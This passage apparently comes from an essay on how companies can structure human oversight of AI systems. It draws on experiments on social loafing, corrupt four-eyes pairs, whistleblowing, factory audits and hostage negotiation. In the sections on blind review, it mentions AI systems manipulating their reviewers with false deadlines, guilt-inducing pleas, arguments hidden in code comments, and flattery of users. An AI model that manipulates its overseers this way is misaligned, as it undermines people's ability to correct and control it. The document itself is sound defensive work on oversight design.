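The formula assumes that reviewers work as carefully with a partner as they do alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to check an automatic system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants thought they were checking alone. The others thought that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

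On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. The gap widened during the 48-minute session. Two partners together covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a real gain from working in pairs, but it clearly showed social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task.

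*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments in which the automatic system sometimes failed. People who shared the checking each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together did no better than one person. For example, if someone working alone finds 80% of failures, each person sharing the work would find 60%. The two would together find only 84% even if their mistakes were unrelated, four percentage points more than one person working alone.

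The loafing disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and teams then did better than individuals. An AI company could get the same benefit by recording each reviewer's verdict separately, since a form that shows only the team's approval invites loafing, and by telling reviewers how they did on simulated bad requests.

### Pairs who talk each other into it

Governments and anti-corruption groups recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to agree to a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 people with a bribery game much like Abbink's. An official who accepted a bribe could do the firm a favour that cost the official a little and outsiders much more. The same people played together for ten rounds.

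Some firms dealt with one official and others with two who had to agree. The two officials first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If one of them continued to object, the firm got no favour, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

A single official completed 25% of possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to share it. The formula for two approvals can't explain this increase, because it gives at most 25%, even if both officials always make the same choice. Something about deciding together made the officials more willing to complete corrupt deals.

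The problem seems to have arisen after the first vote. Both officials initially voted for the favour in 24% of deals when each got the full bribe and 22% when they shared it, slightly below the rate for single officials. When they initially disagreed, the official who wanted the deal got it in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with shared ones. About 12% of the statements in their messages mentioned the harm to other people, while more than half argued for ways of earning more from the firm.

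*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes. This held in both China and Germany, except among German women.

An experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) suggests the opposite. They required two bribers to agree before paying a bribe and didn't let them talk. Bribes fell when people played the game repeatedly, but not when they played it once. We can learn little about overseers from this, though, because the added person was a second briber.

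*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) tested whether talking explains the difference. A bribe went through only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Each official accepted about as often with the chat (52%) as without it (50%), but both accepted 41% of bribes when they could chat and 25% when they couldn't. In terms of the formula, p stayed about the same while ρ rose from about 0 to about 0.6. The exact figures deserve little weight because this is a student's seminar paper, the rewards were snacks, and the statistical test didn't account for the same people deciding several times.

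The officials in these games profited from a wrong decision. AI reviewers normally don't, but two reviewers who both want a project to finish by Friday share a similar interest. To protect the more cautious one, a company could have both vote once, separately, and treat a single refusal as final. They could still talk afterwards, as long as this could only turn an approval into a refusal. This would preserve the main benefit of discussion, which is that a reviewer who has found a flaw can point it out to a colleague who missed it.

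### When the option to report made corruption more stable

In some bribery experiments, allowing people to report wrongdoing increased corruption. In *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 102 people play a longer version of the game, in which firms could also choose an honest deal and officials could demand a bribe.

| Rule | Corrupt deals per ten rounds | Honest deals per ten rounds |
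|---|---|---|
| Nobody can report | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Either side can report, and both lose their gains | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Either side can report, and an official who reports a bribe keeps most of it | 2.4 | 3.4 |

As in Abbink's game, an official could take the bribe and do nothing in return. Firms could punish this if they were able to report the official. Officials who took a bribe delivered the favour 71% of the time when firms could report them, compared with 43% when nobody could report. This effect disappeared when officials who reported a bribe could keep most of it, because they could then safely back out of the bargain.

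The rise from 2.8 to 3.6 corrupt deals could be chance (p = 0.089), but Schikora notes that earlier experiments by Abbink and by Lambsdorff and Frank also found an increase. The option to report also helped by doubling the number of honest deals. Firms had less to fear from an official who demanded a bribe, because they could report the demand.

The threat of exposure can keep people in an arrangement they want to leave, as it may have done with staff at the New York prison. An overseer who has quietly skipped a check for an AI agent, or covered for a colleague who did, may feel similarly trapped. If the company is lenient with people who report their own lapses early, nobody can use those lapses against them. This leniency need not include letting them keep a bribe, which the experiment allowed.

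### What nearly 17,000 factory audits show about teams

Laboratory games leave out most of what a working inspector does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations of Western brands' standards for their suppliers, such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

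| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male one | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male one | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |

Each difference is small, but they multiply in the statistical model, so a brand-paid, mixed-gender team of newcomers would report about 21% more violations than a factory-paid, all-male team with a returning member. Specific training increased the number of violations reported, but general education, measured by whether anyone on the team had a graduate degree, did not increase it significantly. Experience also helped, but each additional year added less, and by the published estimates the benefit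 peaked at around nine years with the company.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. They also adjusted for the drop in violations at each successive audit. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which is close to random for this purpose but not actually random. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so a team that reported more may have been more accurate or merely stricter. The Gujarat trial didn't have this problem because technicians repeated the measurements.

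The result for female auditors may not carry over to AI. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers are women and talk more openly to female auditors, but there is no such reason to prefer one sex when reviewing a language model. Choosing reviewers by sex would also be illegal in many countries. However, reviewers who look for faults in different ways probably still find different ones, so their mistakes are less correlated.

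None of the auditing managers the researchers interviewed said they considered auditors' sex when putting teams together, and few worried about sending the same people back. Several pointed out that a returning auditor works faster. *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill's summary of an earlier version of the study, concludes that the findings support rotating auditors and not letting factories pay for their own audits.

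### Why police negotiators do not command

Another remedy, different from adding a second approver, is to have one person handle the conversation and another make the decision. Police forces have done this for decades. When someone takes hostages or threatens suicide, a trained negotiator talks to them, but an incident commander decides whether to grant a demand or send officers in. Police trainers teach as a rule that the same person shouldn't do both jobs.

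One reason is that a good negotiator has to build a bond with the hostage-taker. Hours of sympathetic listening may persuade them to come out, but can also make the negotiator too hopeful about their intentions or reluctant to approve an assault. The commander has not had those conversations and also hears from people the negotiator doesn't, such as the officers watching the building.

The split also relieves pressure on the negotiator, who can truthfully say that the decision is someone else's. This makes demands for an immediate answer much less effective, and the negotiator doesn't have to refuse anything personally. Many teams add a second negotiator who listens, passes notes and may notice when the first is becoming too involved.

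The evidence for this arrangement is mostly professional experience. Police forces in many countries have adopted it, but there seem to be no controlled comparisons with sieges in which one person did both jobs, and such a trial would be hard to justify. *Friend or Foe* offers some indirect support from a laboratory experiment, in which evaluators favoured people they had a social tie with, even when those people could not bribe them. If a bond biases decisions without any payment, it makes sense to take the decision away from the person who has the bond.

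The split can fail if the commander ignores what the negotiator has learned. During the 1993 siege of a religious group's compound near Waco, Texas, FBI commanders cut off the electricity on a day when two members had come out, and negotiators complained that such pressure was undoing their progress. The siege ended in a fire that killed more than 70 people. Whether a different approach would have saved them is still disputed. At an AI company, a decider who never hears from the tester could similarly overlook a well-founded suspicion that doesn't show up in any test score.

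### Judging the work without the conversation

In the AI version of this split, a tester or reviewer talks with the system, and someone else decides from written evidence, such as the code, the test results and the log of the system's actions. In a blind review, the person deciding doesn't see the conversation.

Replacing the conversation with a written explanation from the system isn't enough, because written messages in the large British persuasion experiment still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of chats with the same models. The tester's summary can also be a problem, since a tester who has become fond of a system may unintentionally understate its faults. The decider should therefore have direct access to the logs, and read any summary only after forming a first opinion.

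Blind review has several drawbacks:

- **It hides manipulation.** A false deadline or an attempt to make the tester feel guilty is strong evidence against a system, but it appears only in the conversation.
- **It can hide good reasons.** Code that looks dangerous may be harmless for a reason that the system explained to the tester.
- **The decider can't ask questions.** A reader who doesn't understand part of the work has to guess, wait or refuse.

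A company can recover much of this. The tester could pass on pointers to evidence, such as a line in a log, without the argument that came with them. The decider could send written questions through the tester. After the decider has recorded a verdict, a third person could read the conversation for signs of manipulation. If the decider then reads it and wants to change the verdict, the record will show what changed, as the private scores did in the essay experiment.

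The method works badly when the conversation itself is being tested. Someone deciding whether a model flatters its users or encourages their delusions must read what it wrote to them, but can at least read transcripts of other people's conversations instead of talking with the model. Blinding is also incomplete whenever the work contains prose, because a model can plead or argue in a program's comments as well as in a chat.

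### Asking an outsider before answering

Two approvals and a separate decider both take up someone's time on every case. It takes less time to refer only doubtful requests to an outsider who has not dealt with the system. Scam targets who consulted someone were less likely to lose money. The overseer gives no answer until the outsider has looked at the request, because a person who has already said yes has to admit a mistake to follow advice to refuse.

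In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how second opinions affect people using an AI's advice. In the first of three experiments, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its opinion on each review and was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw the opinion of another person, who had judged the same review without the AI.

People who saw a second opinion followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results, whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. Participants seem to have become more willing to reject the AI's advice without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

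The design partly explains this disappointing result. The researchers chose the second advisers by how often they agreed with the AI, and the group that agreed least did so on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right about 75% of the reviews, those advisers could have been right about at most 55%, little better than chance. An outsider with real expertise should do better.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. This is mildly encouraging for referral, but those who asked may have differed from those who didn't, and the researchers could only partly account for that.

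Adding more advisers has limited value. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of AI advisers on three prediction tasks. On two of them, people made better decisions with three advisers than with one. Their accuracy in predicting incomes, for example, rose from about 71% to 74%. Five advisers did not reliably beat one on any task. People generally became more confident after receiving advice, however many advisers there were. If a company used AI systems for outside opinions, copies of the same model might also make the same mistakes.

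The main weakness of referral is that a deceived overseer has no doubts to refer. Suppose an overseer would wrongly approve 3.4% of bad requests, feels uneasy about 40% of those, and refers them to an outsider who stops nine out of ten. The error rate falls only to 2.2%, which is twice the rate for two approvers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Fixed triggers would help, because they don't depend on the overseer feeling uneasy. A company could require referral whenever an action is irreversible, gives the system new access or comes with a demand for speed or secrecy.

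### Which structure answers which weakness

The best remedy for attachment is to have someone who doesn't talk with the system make the decisions about it, because that person has no bond to lose. A second approver helps much less if both approvers use the same system every day. Even with a separate decision-maker, an attached tester could stop looking for faults or leave them out of the report, so the decision-maker needs the logs, and rotating testers is still useful.

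Blind review, in which the person deciding doesn't see the system's plea, is especially suited to guarding against misplaced compassion. If the decision simply passes to someone else, that person might still read the plea and feel sorry for the system, and two approvers who both read it would share the same sympathy. Hiding the plea avoids this without asking anyone to suppress their feelings. The tester can still refer the plea to a welfare panel.

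An overseer who dislikes conflict may already know that the answer should be no but avoid saying it. Referral helps because the overseer can truthfully say that the request has to go to someone else, as a police negotiator does. Two separate votes can also help if the system never learns who refused, because it then can't reopen the argument with that person.

The pressure can also come from colleagues. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which participants could exaggerate their performance for money and a leader chose how often to check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. A follow-up study found that leaders gained these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at their expense. A reviewer who checks an approval given by someone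 on the same project may therefore lose colleagues' trust and good opinion by being thorough. Choosing the outside reviewer from another team, and referring the riskiest requests automatically, keeps a check from looking like an accusation.
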